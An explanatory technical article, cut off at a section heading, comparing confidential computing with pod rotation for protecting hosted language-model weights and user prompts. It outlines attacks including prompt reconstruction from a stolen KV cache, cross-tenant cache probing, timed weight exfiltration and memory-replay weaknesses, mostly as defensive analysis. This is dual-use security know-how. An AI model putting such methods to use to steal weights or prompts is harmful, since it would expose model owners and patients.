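# Confidential computing versus workload rotation for protecting AI models and data

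## What needs protecting, and from whom

Confidential computing and workload rotation are two ways to protect an AI model, and the data people send to it, while the model runs on a server. Confidential computing uses processors that keep a program's memory encrypted, so even the people who own and run the server cannot read it. Rotation uses ordinary servers. A controller keeps destroying the running copies of the service and starting fresh ones, so an intruder who gets into a copy soon loses access. Engineers have proposed both methods for hosting large language models, the systems behind chat assistants.

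### The machinery of a hosted model

A server is a physical computer in a data centre, often shared by several customers. A hypervisor is software that lets several virtual machines run on one physical server, called the host, according to the US standards institute NIST (2018). Each virtual machine behaves like a separate computer with its own operating system. A container is lighter than a virtual machine. It packages one program with the libraries it needs, and normally shares the host's kernel, the core of the operating system, with other containers. Kubernetes, a widely used program for starting and stopping containers, groups them into pods of one or more. Its documentation page *Pods* describes pods as "relatively ephemeral, disposable entities", which is why they suit rotation. The heavy arithmetic happens on a graphics processing unit (GPU), a chip that performs the same calculation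 on thousands of numbers at once. The GPU is separate from the main processor and has its own memory, so everything it works on must first be copied there.

The word "host" covers the physical server along with its operating system, its hypervisor and its administrators. The workload is whatever runs on top.

### One request, from prompt to answer

Suppose a doctor pastes a patient's notes into a chat assistant and asks for a summary. Before the request arrives, the service has copied the model's weights, the numbers that training produced, from storage into the GPU's memory. Anyone who copies the weights has the model. The largest models have hundreds of billions to a few trillion weights, according to *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the AI security firm Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. At two bytes each, a trillion weights take up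 two terabytes. The weights may be encrypted in storage, but the GPU calculates with an unencrypted copy.

The doctor's browser encrypts the patient's notes with TLS, the protocol that secures web traffic. A gateway at the edge of the service typically decrypts them to check the account and pass the request on. After that, the notes can appear in plaintext in many places. *Model-Side Confidential Inference Leveraging OpenSSL for End-to-End Encrypted AI Inference Pipelines* (Aziz and Shende, 2025) lists the gateway itself, reverse proxies, logs and monitoring systems, the middleware that connects AI agents to tools, the retrievers that look up documents, and the program that runs the model.

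That program cuts the notes into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and works in two phases. In the first, called prefill, the model processes all the prompt's tokens in parallel. At each layer, it multiplies each token's vector by weight matrices to get a "key" and a "value", which it stores in the KV cache, or attention cache, to avoid recalculating them. In the second phase, called decoding, the model produces the summary one token at a time. For each new token, it reads the weights and the cache again and adds an entry to the cache. *LLMs in Cloud* (Noor, Rafee and colleagues, 2026) puts the cache at tens of gigabytes per session for long documents and extended conversations.

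The cache is as sensitive as the notes, even though it looks like meaningless numbers. *Shadow in the Cache* (Luo, Shao and colleagues, 2025) showed that someone who holds both the cache and the weights can rebuild the prompt. One of the paper's attacks recovers the prompt one token at a time. It runs candidate tokens through a private copy of the model, compares each resulting cache entry with the stolen one, keeps the candidate that matches and moves to the next position. The paper also reports that production systems almost always process, move and store the cache in plaintext, because encrypting gigabytes of it would slow the answers too much.

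The finished summary returns along the same path as the prompt, in plaintext until the service encrypts it and sends it to the doctor's browser. Any log that recorded the exchange holds a copy until the operator deletes the log. *Architecture Summary*, from the GPU maker NVIDIA, adds two smaller items to the list of what needs protecting: the intermediate results of the calculation and the request's metadata, such as who sent it and when.

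### Data at rest, in transit and in use

Engineers sort data into three states. Data at rest is in storage, data in transit is crossing a network, and data in use is in memory or in a processor while a program works on it. The Confidential Computing Consortium, a Linux Foundation project of hardware vendors, cloud providers and software developers, uses this division in *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022) and notes that protection for the first two states is now common. In the doctor's case, disk encryption protects the stored weights and TLS protects the notes as they cross the internet.

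Ordinary encryption does not protect the model or the data while the GPU is working on them. The model multiplies vectors by weights, and multiplying encrypted numbers gives useless results, so the service has to hold the keys and decrypt both first. Anyone who controls the underlying operating system can then read the decrypted numbers from memory, or take the keys and decrypt the stored files later.

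Homomorphic encryption offers a mathematical way around this by allowing calculation on data that stays encrypted throughout. Pattern Labs and Anthropic judge it not yet usable at the scale and speed that AI inference (running a trained model to get answers) requires. The Consortium adds that the technique does not by itself guarantee that the server performed the right calculation. In practice, a hosted model exposes its weights and its users' prompts to the machine it runs on, unless the machine's hardware prevents it.

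### The three parties

The model owner trained or adapted the model and wants nobody else to have the weights. The data owner, such as a hospital, supplies the prompts and receives the answers. The infrastructure operator runs the servers and may be a cloud company or a firm's own computing department.

NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes what the model owner, the data owner and the operator fear from one another. The model owner fears that the operator's administrators, or the host software they control, will copy the weights. The data owner fears that the same people will read the prompts, and that the model owner will misuse or leak the data the model takes in. The operator runs other people's code, which may try to gain privileges it should not have or break out of its virtual machine into the host. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic,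 the operator also has a commercial motive to protect its customers' weights and data, since a cloud company wins customers if it can assure them that it has no access to either.

One organisation can have two of these roles, which changes who needs protection from whom. An AI laboratory that serves its own model from rented servers distrusts the cloud company. If the hospital instead runs the laboratory's model in its own data centre, the hospital is both data owner and operator, and the laboratory's secret is in a customer's building. NVIDIA's *Introduction* to its reference design describes most current inference as a compromise, in which laboratories protect their models by serving them through cloud interfaces, although business customers would rather process their data in places they control. Research on isolation sometimes assumes that no party trusts any other, as with the user, model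 owner and cloud provider in the running example in *Tyche* (2025), a paper on managing trust in the cloud.

### The attackers

Six kinds of attacker matter for the comparison. Each of them starts from a different place.

A remote attacker targeting the inference service starts with only an internet connection. The service has to accept input from strangers, and a bug in the code that parses it can let the attacker run commands inside the pod. The inference program and the libraries beneath it are large, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic consider flaws in any of this software a danger, including flaws in the Linux kernel and the PyTorch machine-learning library. Once inside, the attacker can generally read what the service can read, including the weights and the prompts passing through.

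A thief who steals a password, access token or key from someone who runs the service or its cloud account can log in and issue commands that look legitimate, without exploiting a bug. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe a case on Amazon's cloud in which a thief with an administrator's account finds the encrypted weights in a storage bucket, identifies the key that encrypted them, and gives the account permission to decrypt them with a single edit to the key's access policy.

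A hostile host administrator already has full rights over the server, and on an ordinary machine can inspect the memory of any workload running there. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* includes the cluster, storage, network and support teams among the people with privileged access to the platform, so the threat isn't limited to a single rogue employee. An outsider who has taken over the host's operating system or hypervisor has the same powers. The Consortium covers both administrators and such outsiders with the phrase "owner/operator/pwner" of a platform, where "pwner" is hackers' slang for someone who has seized control of a machine.

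The attacker may be another tenant, a paying customer who shares the hardware or the running model. Some services let users share a KV cache, so a prompt that opens with the same words as an earlier one is answered sooner. *CachePrune* (2026) describes how an attacker can reconstruct another user's prompt piece by piece, by submitting guesses at the text and checking whether the service reused a cached entry. Luo and colleagues doubt that this works well against modern systems, which commonly store the cache in blocks of sixteen tokens. The attacker must guess a whole block correctly to detect a match, and a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens allows about 10^80 possible blocks. Their figure treats every block as equally likely, but an attacker who knows the wording of a standard form and lacks only the patient's surname needs far fewer guesses.

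A person with physical access might be a technician, a burglar or an official with a warrant. Opinions differ on which physical attacks a defence should have to stop. The Consortium includes basic physical attacks in the scope of confidential computing, such as extracting data from memory chips, watching the traffic on a bus and plugging a hostile device into a port. It excludes attacks that need long or invasive access to the hardware, such as scraping a chip open and probing it with an electron microscope. NVIDIA says its reference design does not protect against physical attacks, and does not distinguish between basic and invasive ones.

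An attacker can compromise a service before it starts by poisoning its image, the stored template from which Kubernetes creates containers. An image usually includes software from many outside sources. If an attacker plants malicious code in one of those components, or adds it by breaking into the system that builds the image, that code runs in every container created from the image, with the same access to weights and prompts as the genuine program.

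A capable attacker moves between these starting positions. An intruder who escapes from a pod into the host's kernel is effectively a hostile administrator. Attackers also vary in skill and money. The RAND Corporation, a US research institute, grades the security of model weights on five levels, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic adopt its scale. The top two levels are meant to withstand theft by attackers ranging from leading hacking organisations and state-sponsored groups to the most capable nation-states.

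### The two proposals

Confidential computing aims to free the model owner and the data owner from having to trust the host. The Consortium defines it as protecting data while a processor works on it, "by performing computation in a hardware-based, attested Trusted Execution Environment". A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a region of a processor and its memory that gives some assurance that outsiders cannot view or alter the data inside, or alter the code. Outsiders include the other programs on the machine, the host operating system and hypervisor, the administrators and the owner of the hardware. "Attested" means that the hardware signs a statement of what software it has loaded, which the model owner can check before handing over the key to the weights. The Consortium's stated goal is to make reading the protected data an attack that is no longer "economically or logically viable",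 not to guarantee absolute security, and it concedes that a nation-state may judge viability differently from a criminal.

Rotation limits how long an intruder can stay in a pod but leaves the host's powers unchanged. A controller deletes each pod when it reaches a set age, called the rotation interval, or earlier if an alarm goes off, and starts a replacement from the original clean image. Anything the intruder put in the old pod's memory or temporary storage is deleted with it, and the intruder has to break in again. Rotation is a form of automated moving target defence (AMTD), which keeps changing a system so that an attacker's knowledge of it goes out of date.

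In May 2025, *ADA* (Sheriff, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proposed an "Adaptive Defense Agent" that rotates AI workloads on Kubernetes. The paper, whose authors include engineers at Cisco and R6 Security, presents the agent as an alternative to defences built on "complex and expensive confidential or trusted computing solutions", and as easier to deploy because many teams already run Kubernetes. But its plans for future work include rotating pods inside Intel's and AMD's trusted execution environments to deal with insiders and compromised hosts.

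## How rotation limits an intruder's time

### Where the idea came from

Engineers used scheduled rebuilding to protect ordinary web servers before anyone applied it to AI. In an early version, called self-cleansing intrusion tolerance, a controller takes each server offline in turn, restores it to a clean state and puts it back into service. Bangalore and Sood (2009), in *Securing web servers using self-cleansing intrusion tolerance (SCIT)*, load-tested a web application that worked this way and found little increase in response time. The method is designed to limit the damage from break-ins, on the assumption that some will succeed.

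Justin Smith, then at the cloud software company Pivotal, proposed a broader version in a blog post that Devopedia's *Three Rs of Security* dates to April 2016. In the post, now online as VMware's *The Three R's of Enterprise Security*, he argued that attacks hidden in a data centre for months need time, working credentials and badly configured or unpatched software. His remedy was to "rotate, repave and repair": change credentials every few minutes or hours, rebuild every server and application from a known good state every few hours, and install security patches within hours of their release. ADA's designers use "rotation" for what Smith called repaving, whereas his "rotate" refers to changing credentials.

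ADA automates repaving but leaves most of the repairing to its operators, and a server rebuilt with the same unpatched program still has the same vulnerability. VMware's *Faster is Still Safer* (2026) says that AI tools have cut the time attackers need to develop an exploit from months to hours. VMware sells a platform that does all three jobs, so it has a reason to stress the danger. But if the claim is right, it supports fast patching more strongly than rebuilding alone.

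Rebuilding is one technique within AMTD. Others change a system's network addresses, memory layout or operating system. *Quantitative Evaluation of Dynamic Platform Techniques as a Defensive Mechanism* (Okhravi, Riordan and Carter, 2014) distinguishes two properties that such a defence can have. It provides cleanup if it wipes each machine to a pristine state before reusing it, and diversity if the next machine differs from the last, so that an exploit which worked on one may fail on the other. *Don't Wait to be Breached!* (2019) proposed both for cloud applications. Kubernetes or a similar platform would continuously regenerate the machines, and the application's parts would switch between programming languages. ADA's basic cycle provides cleanup but not diversity.

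### One rotation, step by step

ADA is a controller, a program that runs inside a Kubernetes cluster and manages pods through Kubernetes' ordinary interface. The AI application needs no changes. Sheriff and colleagues' main example is NVIDIA's NIM, a ready-made container for serving a model.

An operator attaches a policy to the workload, either as an annotation in its Kubernetes settings or as a separate object. The policy sets the rotation interval, the method of replacement and any conditions for replacing a pod early. The controller continually compares each pod's age with the interval. When a pod is due for replacement, the controller triggers a rolling update, in which Kubernetes starts new pods from the original image and removes the old ones in stages so that the service stays up. Each new pod has a new network address and starts with empty memory and temporary storage. An intruder's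 connection to the old pod drops when that pod is removed.

R6 Security's *AI Inference Is Static. Attackers Know It* suggests restarting pods that run NIM containers about every 60 minutes, with random variation ("jitter"). A new pod can't serve requests until it has loaded the model, so R6 keeps warm standby pods cached in memory, which it says cuts the start-up time to about 15 seconds. R6 sells a rotation product for AI inference, and Zsolt Nemeth, who co-wrote the ADA paper, works there. The paper's sample policy has an R6 web domain in its header.

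ADA can also change the pod rather than just replace it. In the paper's example, the controller responds to an alert for high GPU use, which might mean that an intruder is mining cryptocurrency. It switches the pod to a hardened image, sets its GPU allowance to zero and turns on a "secure" mode. Sheriff and colleagues describe the result as a restricted service that stays available. But a large language model without a GPU would be too slow for most users, so in practice this response is close to shutting the pod down.

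### What survives a rotation

By default, rotation leaves storage volumes and configuration files unchanged. In *MTD CBITS*, Bardas, Sundaramurthy and colleagues describe a system they built to replace running virtual machines. They warn that an intruder may hide a backdoor in stored data and use it to regain access after each replacement. They leave that problem to separate tools that check the data's integrity.

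Rotation also leaves the container image unchanged. If someone poisoned the image, every new pod is poisoned too. If the image has a programming flaw, the intruder can use the same exploit on the new pod. The pod's new network address does little to stop this when the exploit travels inside a request, because a public service forwards requests to whichever pods are running and the attacker doesn't need to know their addresses.

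Deleting a pod does not cancel a password that a thief has already copied, although Sheriff and colleagues list "nullify compromised credentials within the pod" among the aims of each rotation. Someone has to change the password as well, and elsewhere the paper recommends rotating credentials on the same schedule as the pods.

Even changing passwords can fail if a new one leaks. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) set an AI attacker against AI defenders on practice networks. In one run, a defender using Claude Opus 4.6 changed credentials and added firewall rules, which together blocked 6,192 attempts to guess passwords. But the defender had left the default logins on the monitoring system. The attacker found the new administrator password in that system's logs and, four and a half hours into the run, used it to extract account secrets from the network's central directory. The attacker did not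 get in through a software flaw in any of the paper's experiments.

### What experiments have measured

Sheriff and colleagues propose four measures for ADA: the time it takes to evict an intruder, the extra work it creates for the attacker, its effect on the service's uptime and speed, and its computing overhead. They report no results for any of these measures. They base their security claims on reasoning and on older literature, which includes experiments but none on AI workloads.

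The nearest equivalent to rotation is a test of rebooting at MIT Lincoln Laboratory. Donovan, McLamb and colleagues, in *Quantitative Evaluation of Moving Target Technology*, used an operating system that starts from a read-only disc, so every reboot returns the computer to a clean state. They simulated users on 55 machines for 22 hours at each setting. One web page in 40 was infected, which worked out at 0.75 infections per machine per hour. If infections arrive at random at a rate of c per hour and reboots at a rate of r per hour, the attacker holds a given machine for c/(c + r) of the time. The formula gives 60% for a reboot every two hours on average, 43% for every hour, 27% for every half hour and 11% for every ten minutes. (The paper's own table has the compromised and uncompromised columns swapped.)

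In the experiment, the attacker's share of the machines generally fell as reboots became more frequent. The attacker still captured a few machines quickly, fewer than a tenth of them, but took far longer to capture 30%. Each attack had to wait for a user to open an infected page, which took 80 minutes on average. An attacker who can send an exploit straight to an AI service doesn't have to wait for a user. If that attacker gets back in after ten minutes on average and the pods restart hourly, then by the same formula the attacker has access 86% of the time.

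Okhravi and colleagues, from the same laboratory, tested diversity by moving a running application at random among up to five machines with different operating systems, leaving it on each for 40 to 60 seconds. During each 15-minute trial, the attacker gained one or both of two real exploits, which together worked on three of the five systems. They ran 300 trials for each setting and measured how much of the time the attacker held control for longer than a target period.

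Having more systems in the pool helped the attacker when the attack needed 60 to 120 seconds of control, but helped the defender when it needed longer. The researchers were so surprised that they first suspected an error. An attacker who needs more time has to keep control through several moves, so the application must land on one vulnerable system after another. With three vulnerable systems out of five and no immediate repeats, the chance is 60% for the first system, 30% for two in a row and 15% for three. ADA gets no such benefit by default because all its pods come from the same image, so an exploit that works on one will normally work on the next.

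Rotating among different versions of a program would restore some of that benefit, but less than the number of versions suggests. Sengupta and Chowdhary (2026), in *ε-Indistinguishability in Moving Target Defense*, rotated a small service on Amazon's cloud among four versions of Python and timed its replies from a nearby machine. One version was about a third of a millisecond slower than the others, so an observer could always identify it, and the four versions hid the service only as well as three would. In a larger system with 27 combinations of web server, Python version and database, an observer could narrow the choice to nine. Frequent rotation helps because an observer can average out random delays only while the same version stays active. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of measurements. An observer taking ten measurements a second collects 36,000 in an hour, which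 cuts the error by a factor of about 190, so hourly rotation does little to stop a patient observer.

Some experiments measured whether the service stayed up. *The INSuRE Project* (2017) describes a student team at UT Dallas, working with Argonne National Laboratory, that switched a website between two web server programs at random intervals of 15 to 60 seconds. Under simulated attack, the site ran normally 76% of the time with switching and 13% without it. However, uptime is a poor measure of protection against theft, since a thief usually wants the service to keep running.

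*Modeling and Authentication Analysis of Self-Cleansing Intrusion-Tolerant System Based on GSPN* (2026) tested a more recent prototype for data leaks. The prototype ran services in containers, which were cleaned at rates from one to 15 times the lowest setting and attacked for 30 minutes at each rate. The risk of a leak fell steadily as cleaning became more frequent. Availability rose at first and then declined, because each cleaning took the server offline for a while. The test counted triggering a memory flaw of a kind that can expose data as a leak, so it did not measure how much data an attacker could copy out.

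Two other results from the same work apply to AI services, which usually run many copies of a model. In the paper's mathematical model, the chance that at least one server leaks rose with the number of servers. When an attacker could forge commands from the controller, servers crashed and cleaning stopped until an administrator repaired them. Making servers verify the sender of each command fixed most of this but added about 12 milliseconds to each exchange.

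Timing also matters when an attack must pass through several machines. Bardas and colleagues modelled a web shop in which an intruder reaches the target server through two others. The system replaces the three machines every 10, 11 and 11 minutes, and replacing any of them breaks the attack. If all three schedules start together, many replacements coincide, and the attacker faces 262 separate interruptions a day. Shifting two of the starting times by one and six minutes raises this to 381 with the same number of replacements. In the worst case the team measured, 0.61% of user requests failed while it replaced a group of database servers. The team did not test the system against live attacks.

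### The FlipIt game

A more general way to decide how often to reset a system comes from game theory. van Dijk, Juels and colleagues (2013), in *FlipIt*, modelled an attacker and a defender who compete for control of one resource, such as a password or a server. Either player can take control at any moment by paying a fixed cost. Neither sees the other's moves, and a player learns who was in control only by making a move. Each player's score is the fraction of time in control minus the average spending on moves:

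benefit = γ − kα

Here γ is the fraction of time in control, α is the number of moves per unit of time and k is the cost of one move, in units of time. If k is ten minutes, a move costs as much as ten minutes of control is worth.

The best schedule depends on what the attacker can find out. If the attacker learns nothing during the game, the defender does best with resets at equal intervals from a random starting point. The proof compares this with schedules that draw each gap independently from a fixed probability distribution. If the attacker can find out when the last reset happened, equal intervals let the attacker predict the next one, move straight after it and hold the resource almost all the time.

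Against that attacker, the defender should randomise the time between resets. One good choice is the exponential distribution, which makes a reset equally likely in the next minute however long ago the last one was, so knowing the time of the last reset doesn't help the attacker. Bowers, van Dijk and colleagues report in *Defending Against the Unknown Enemy* that this gives the defender a benefit, out of a maximum of 1, of about 0.13 when both sides' moves cost the same and 0.75 when the attacker's moves cost four times as much as the defender's.

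If resets are cheap enough, the defender can reset often enough to make attacks unprofitable. An attacker who takes over just after a reset keeps control for at most one full interval. If the interval is shorter than the attacker's cost k, measured in time of control, even a perfectly timed attack loses money. An attacker who can't time the move arrives halfway through an interval on average, so any interval shorter than 2k is enough. Bowers and colleagues give the example of a company with 10,000 document keys. Stealing them all costs the attacker $10,000, and each key then earns the attacker $4 a year, so the theft takes three months to pay for itself. Rotating the keys slightly more often than that removes the profit and costs the company about $4 per key per year.

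The same reasoning supports rotating virtual machines or pods, which are much easier to rebuild than physical servers, and using R6's jitter rather than a fixed interval. But pod rotation differs from the game in two ways that reduce the benefit. First, the resets aren't secret. An intruder whose connection suddenly drops knows the pod has gone and can start breaking in again at once. Random timing makes it harder to plan a long operation around the next reset, but it doesn't delay the intruder's return.

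Second, the game rewards players for the time they spend in control. This fits users' prompts fairly well, because new ones keep arriving and an intruder who is inside a pod half the time can read about half of what passes through it. It fits the weights badly, because they stay the same from day to day and a thief who has copied them once gains nothing more by staying.

### How long it takes to steal a model

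For the weights, the time that matters is how long a thief needs to copy the whole file. The figures in this part are illustrative and do not come from an experiment.

Suppose the thief can send data out at B bytes per second, each pod runs for a time T, and the thief needs a time r to get back in after each replacement. If r is longer than T, the thief never gets in. If r is shorter, the thief can copy B × (T − r) bytes of the weights from each pod. The weights don't change from one pod to the next, so the thief can resume where the last transfer stopped, and rotation only makes the theft take T/(T − r) times as long.

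A model with 250 billion weights at two bytes each takes up 500 GB. Without rotation, a thief can copy it in 67 minutes over a connection of 1 gigabit per second, or 125 MB per second. If the workload rotates every hour and the thief needs ten minutes to get back in, that leaves 50 minutes of copying per cycle. The thief can copy 375 GB in the first cycle and the remaining 125 GB in the second.

If the operator limits outbound traffic to 10 MB per second, the thief gets 30 GB per cycle and needs 17 cycles, so they must break in 16 more times after the first entry. If the thief has a 10% chance of being caught at each re-entry, the chance of getting through all 16 is 0.9^16, or about 19%. The table adds a 15-minute interval for comparison, and its times include the first ten-minute break-in.

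| Rotation interval | Outbound speed | Cycles needed | Total time | Thief's chance of success if each re-entry carries a 10% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 125 MB/s | 1 | 77 minutes | 100% |
| 60 minutes | 125 MB/s | 2 | 87 minutes | 90% |
| 15 minutes | 125 MB/s | 14 | 3.4 hours | 25% |
| None | 10 MB/s | 1 | 14 hours | 100% |
| 60 minutes | 10 MB/s | 17 | 17 hours | 19% |
| 15 minutes | 10 MB/s | 167 | 42 hours | about 1 in 40 million |

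The traffic limit slows the thief much more than rotation does. Adding the limit to hourly rotation lengthens the theft from an hour and a half to 17 hours, whereas adding hourly rotation to a limited connection adds only about three hours. Rotation also forces the thief to break in repeatedly, but that hurts the thief only if someone is watching. Without detection, every theft in the table eventually succeeds. Rotation therefore needs both a traffic limit and a way to notice re-entry.

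The model's assumptions favor rotation in some ways. It counts only the thief's risk of being caught at each re-entry, although a monitoring system might also notice a steady 14-hour transfer from a pod that never restarts. It assumes that catching the thief ends the attack, but if the alarm only triggers an early rotation and nobody fixes the flaw, the thief can come back through it. It also assumes that the thief uses one pod at a time. A thief with a working exploit could enter ten identical pods and copy a different part of the file from each, so the traffic limit has to cover the whole service.

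The ten-minute re-entry time may be too long as well. If the thief has automated the attack and regains access within ten seconds, hourly rotation lengthens the theft by less than 1%.

A chat service can work under a tight traffic limit because its answers are small. A thousand-word answer in English takes up about 6 kilobytes, so a limit of 10 MB per second allows more than 1,500 of them every second. The operator has to enforce the limit outside the pod, where an intruder who controls the pod can't switch it off.

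Sheriff and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker may copy the weights out before the next rotation, and recommend access controls and network rules to prevent it. Against model theft, their table of threats lists splitting the model across machines and randomising the layout of memory, but not replacing pods. They don't explain how ADA would do either. Splitting could help in principle, since Bowers and colleagues point out that dividing a secret among several servers multiplies the attacker's work by forcing them to take over every server. The gain would be smaller if one exploit worked on all of them.

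### Limits that ADA's authors concede

Sheriff and colleagues accept that rotation may not stop a fast "smash and grab" and may only clean up afterwards. The time a theft takes depends on how much data the intruder wants. Large weights take minutes or hours to copy, but a patient's notes or an access key takes up only a few kilobytes and can be copied in well under a second. No practical rotation interval protects such small files from an intruder who is already in the pod.

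Rotation also suits only work that a new pod can pick up easily. ADA is designed for stateless services, which keep nothing important between requests. A fine-tuning job or a long-running AI agent would lose its progress unless the software regularly saved it and restored it in the next pod, which the ADA paper leaves to future work. Even ordinary inference has some state. The attention cache for an open conversation is lost with the pod's memory, so the new pod has to process the conversation again from the start. If the operator saves the cache to avoid this, the saved copy survives rotation and needs protecting too.

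Deleting a pod also destroys evidence, since the memory that ADA wipes may hold the only trace of how the intruder got in. The paper describes an attacker who gains a foothold, loses it to a rotation before anyone notices, and soon infects a fresh pod. The operator sees healthy new pods and never learns about the flaw the attacker used. Sheriff and colleagues recommend keeping tamper-proof logs outside the pods and using monitoring tools that distinguish routine restarts from suspicious ones. More frequent rotation makes both more necessary, because each pod leaves a shorter record.

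ADA depends on a secure Kubernetes control plane, the part of the cluster that decides which pods run and where. An attacker who takes it over can stop the rotations or replace the clean image with a malicious one. ADA's controller is also a target because it needs permission to delete and create pods. The ADA paper recommends giving it no other permissions.

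## How the processor and GPU keep the host out

Rotation leaves the host able to read a pod's memory. Confidential computing prevents this through changes to two chips. The main processor blocks the hypervisor's access to a virtual machine's memory, and the GPU blocks the rest of the server's access to GPU memory. The two chips also have to exchange data through wires and memory that the host can watch.

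### A separate key for each virtual machine

A confidential virtual machine runs an ordinary operating system and ordinary programs, but the processor shields its memory from the host. Intel's version is Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), and AMD's is Secure Encrypted Virtualization with Secure Nested Paging (SEV-SNP). An older Intel technology, Software Guard Extensions (SGX), shields a single program instead. Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, found TDX considerably easier to use for complex AI software. However, TDX requires the data's owner to trust the virtual machine's whole operating system and its services, while SGX can work with only a minimal library.

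When the host starts a confidential virtual machine, the processor gives it a random encryption key that is unique to that machine and lasts only as long as it does. An engine in the processor's on-chip memory controller encrypts data with AES on its way to the memory modules and decrypts it on the way back. The data is in plaintext in the chip's registers and caches. No software, including the hypervisor, can read the key, so an administrator who dumps the server's memory doesn't get the doctor's notes. Chrapek and colleagues note that in servers with two processors, a dedicated unit also encrypts the data travelling between the chips and checks it for tampering.

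### Who controls the page tables

Encryption alone would not stop the hypervisor from extracting a virtual machine's secrets. A virtual machine numbers its memory from zero, as if it had the whole computer to itself, and page tables translate those numbers into real locations. On an ordinary server, the hypervisor writes these tables. When a web server inside the virtual machine is about to send out a harmless file, the hypervisor could change the tables so that the file's address leads to a page of passwords. The web server would then decrypt the passwords and send them out.

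On Intel processors, only the TDX module, a small program signed by Intel, can edit the tables for private memory. It runs in a processor mode that the hypervisor can't enter or inspect. To give a virtual machine another page, the hypervisor must send a request to the module. The module checks its record of every physical page, rejects the request if the page is already assigned to another confidential machine, and otherwise adds the page to the tables. The software inside the virtual machine must then accept the page before using it. The hypervisor still controls a second set of tables for shared memory, which the virtual machine uses for anything it deliberately exposes, such as network traffic it has already encrypted.

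AMD lets the hypervisor keep writing the tables but has the processor check them. The reverse map table has an entry for each page of memory that records which virtual machine owns the page and its address in that machine. If the hypervisor's translation disagrees with the entry, the processor raises a fault. The virtual machine also validates each page once before using it. If the hypervisor later reassigns the page, the entry is no longer marked as validated, and the processor raises an exception in the virtual machine the next time it accesses that address. A separate security processor on the same chip runs AMD's firmware, creates the keys and sets up each virtual machine.

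The hypervisor regularly takes back control of a processor core, for example to let another customer's machine run. At that moment the registers may hold a key or part of a prompt. Both designs save the registers in protected memory and clear the private values before the hypervisor runs. The hypervisor still decides when a confidential machine runs and how much memory it gets.

### What the memory encryption leaves out

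Intel and AMD chose deterministic memory encryption, which attackers later exploited. The ciphertext depends only on the key, the data and the data's physical address, so writing the same value to the same place twice produces the same ciphertext. An observer can't read the value directly, but can see when it changes and when it changes back.

The encryption also lacks freshness, the guarantee that memory returns the latest value written. Suppose a hospital's server records in memory that a doctor's access has ended. Someone who copied the ciphertext at that address the day before, and is able to write it back, can restore the doctor's access. The old ciphertext still decrypts correctly because the key and the address haven't changed.

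Processors usually prevent this by keeping a counter for each piece of memory. The processor mixes the counter into the encryption and increases it at every write, so that repeated values look different and old ones no longer decrypt. But the counters take up memory and slow down reads. Processors handle memory in lines of 64 bytes, and a terabyte contains about 17 billion of them. An eight-byte counter for each line would increase memory use by an eighth. An attacker could also roll back the counters along with the data, so the processor has to keep counters for the counters, and so on up to a single value that stays inside the chip. With eight counters to a line, that makes a tree of about a dozen levels for one terabyte. The processor can keep the upper levels in its cache, but many reads would still need at least one extra memory access.

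Intel's first SGX processors had such a tree, but it covered a protected region of only 128 MB. A 500 GB model is about 4,000 times as large. Intel dropped the tree when it brought SGX to big servers with hundreds of gigabytes of protected memory, and TDX doesn't have one either.

The loss is small for the weights themselves, since the virtual machine writes them once and then only reads them. Encryption keys and short status values are more exposed because programs repeatedly handle them in the same places. An attacker who recovers the right key can decrypt the weights without having studied their ciphertext.

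### TDX's two integrity modes

These weaknesses are easier to exploit if an attacker can see and change the ciphertext. TDX has two modes for controlling this access, and the server's firmware settings determine which one it uses.

The first mode, logical integrity, attaches one extra bit to each 64-byte line to mark it as private. If the hypervisor reads a marked line, it gets zeros instead of the ciphertext. If it writes to the line, the write clears the mark, and the processor raises an error when the virtual machine next reads the line, stopping the machine before it uses the altered data. This works against software, which has to go through the processor, but a person who has wired equipment to the memory modules can change the data and the mark together.

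Cryptographic integrity, the second mode, keeps the mark and adds a 28-bit authentication code, a checksum that only someone with the secret key can calculate. Both fit into spare bits that server memory already has for error correction. Someone who alters a line at random has about a 1 in 268 million chance of matching the code, and a failed attempt stops the virtual machine. But this mode doesn't provide freshness, because a complete old line still passes the check if it is put back at its old address with its old code.

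SEV-SNP has no authentication code, but its reverse map table stops the hypervisor from writing to private pages. The table doesn't block reads, so on many AMD processors the hypervisor can watch the ciphertext change. Deterministic encryption is therefore a concern even without physical access.

| | TDX, logical integrity | TDX, cryptographic integrity | AMD SEV-SNP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypervisor reads private memory | Gets zeros | Gets zeros | Gets ciphertext, unless a newer chip hides it |
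| Hypervisor writes to private memory | Virtual machine stops at next read | Virtual machine stops at next read | Processor blocks the write |
| Someone alters the memory modules' contents | No detection | Almost certain detection | No detection |
| Someone puts back an old line at the same address | No detection | No detection | No detection |

### Extending the protection to the GPU

These protections end at the processor and its memory. Devices such as disks and network cards, which the host controls, normally read and write memory without involving the processor, so TDX and SEV-SNP block devices from accessing private pages. A disk still works because it can store ciphertext without decrypting it, but a GPU can't multiply encrypted weights. It therefore needs a protected area of its own and a safe way to load data into it.

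Academic researchers designed confidential GPUs before any manufacturer sold one. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, recount that Graviton, a 2018 proposal to change the GPU's command processor, was only emulated because outsiders couldn't modify NVIDIA's chips. NVIDIA then built confidential computing into its Hopper-generation H100 and released it for early use in 2023. Its engineers had started from a function that stops people copying films by preventing any part of the GPU that reads decrypted video from writing elsewhere.

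NVIDIA has published little about how the feature works internally. Gu and colleagues, from IBM Research and Ohio State University, reconstructed much of it. They added monitoring code to NVIDIA's open-source drivers, intercepted calls from its closed-source drivers and compared the results with NVIDIA's patents. Their server had AMD processors with SEV-SNP and eight H100s, one of which they assigned to a confidential virtual machine.

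Three small controllers inside the GPU handle most of its security. The Foundation Security Processor starts first and checks NVIDIA's signature on the firmware that loads next. The GPU System Processor then manages the GPU's resources and negotiates encryption keys. The Secure Processor (SEC2) verifies signed commands, decrypts incoming data and wipes memory. NVIDIA's patents and one of its conference talks differ on whether the Foundation Security Processor or SEC2 switches on confidential mode. Gu and colleagues consider the difference unimportant for security because both controllers are inside the trusted boundary.

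### How a block of weights reaches the GPU

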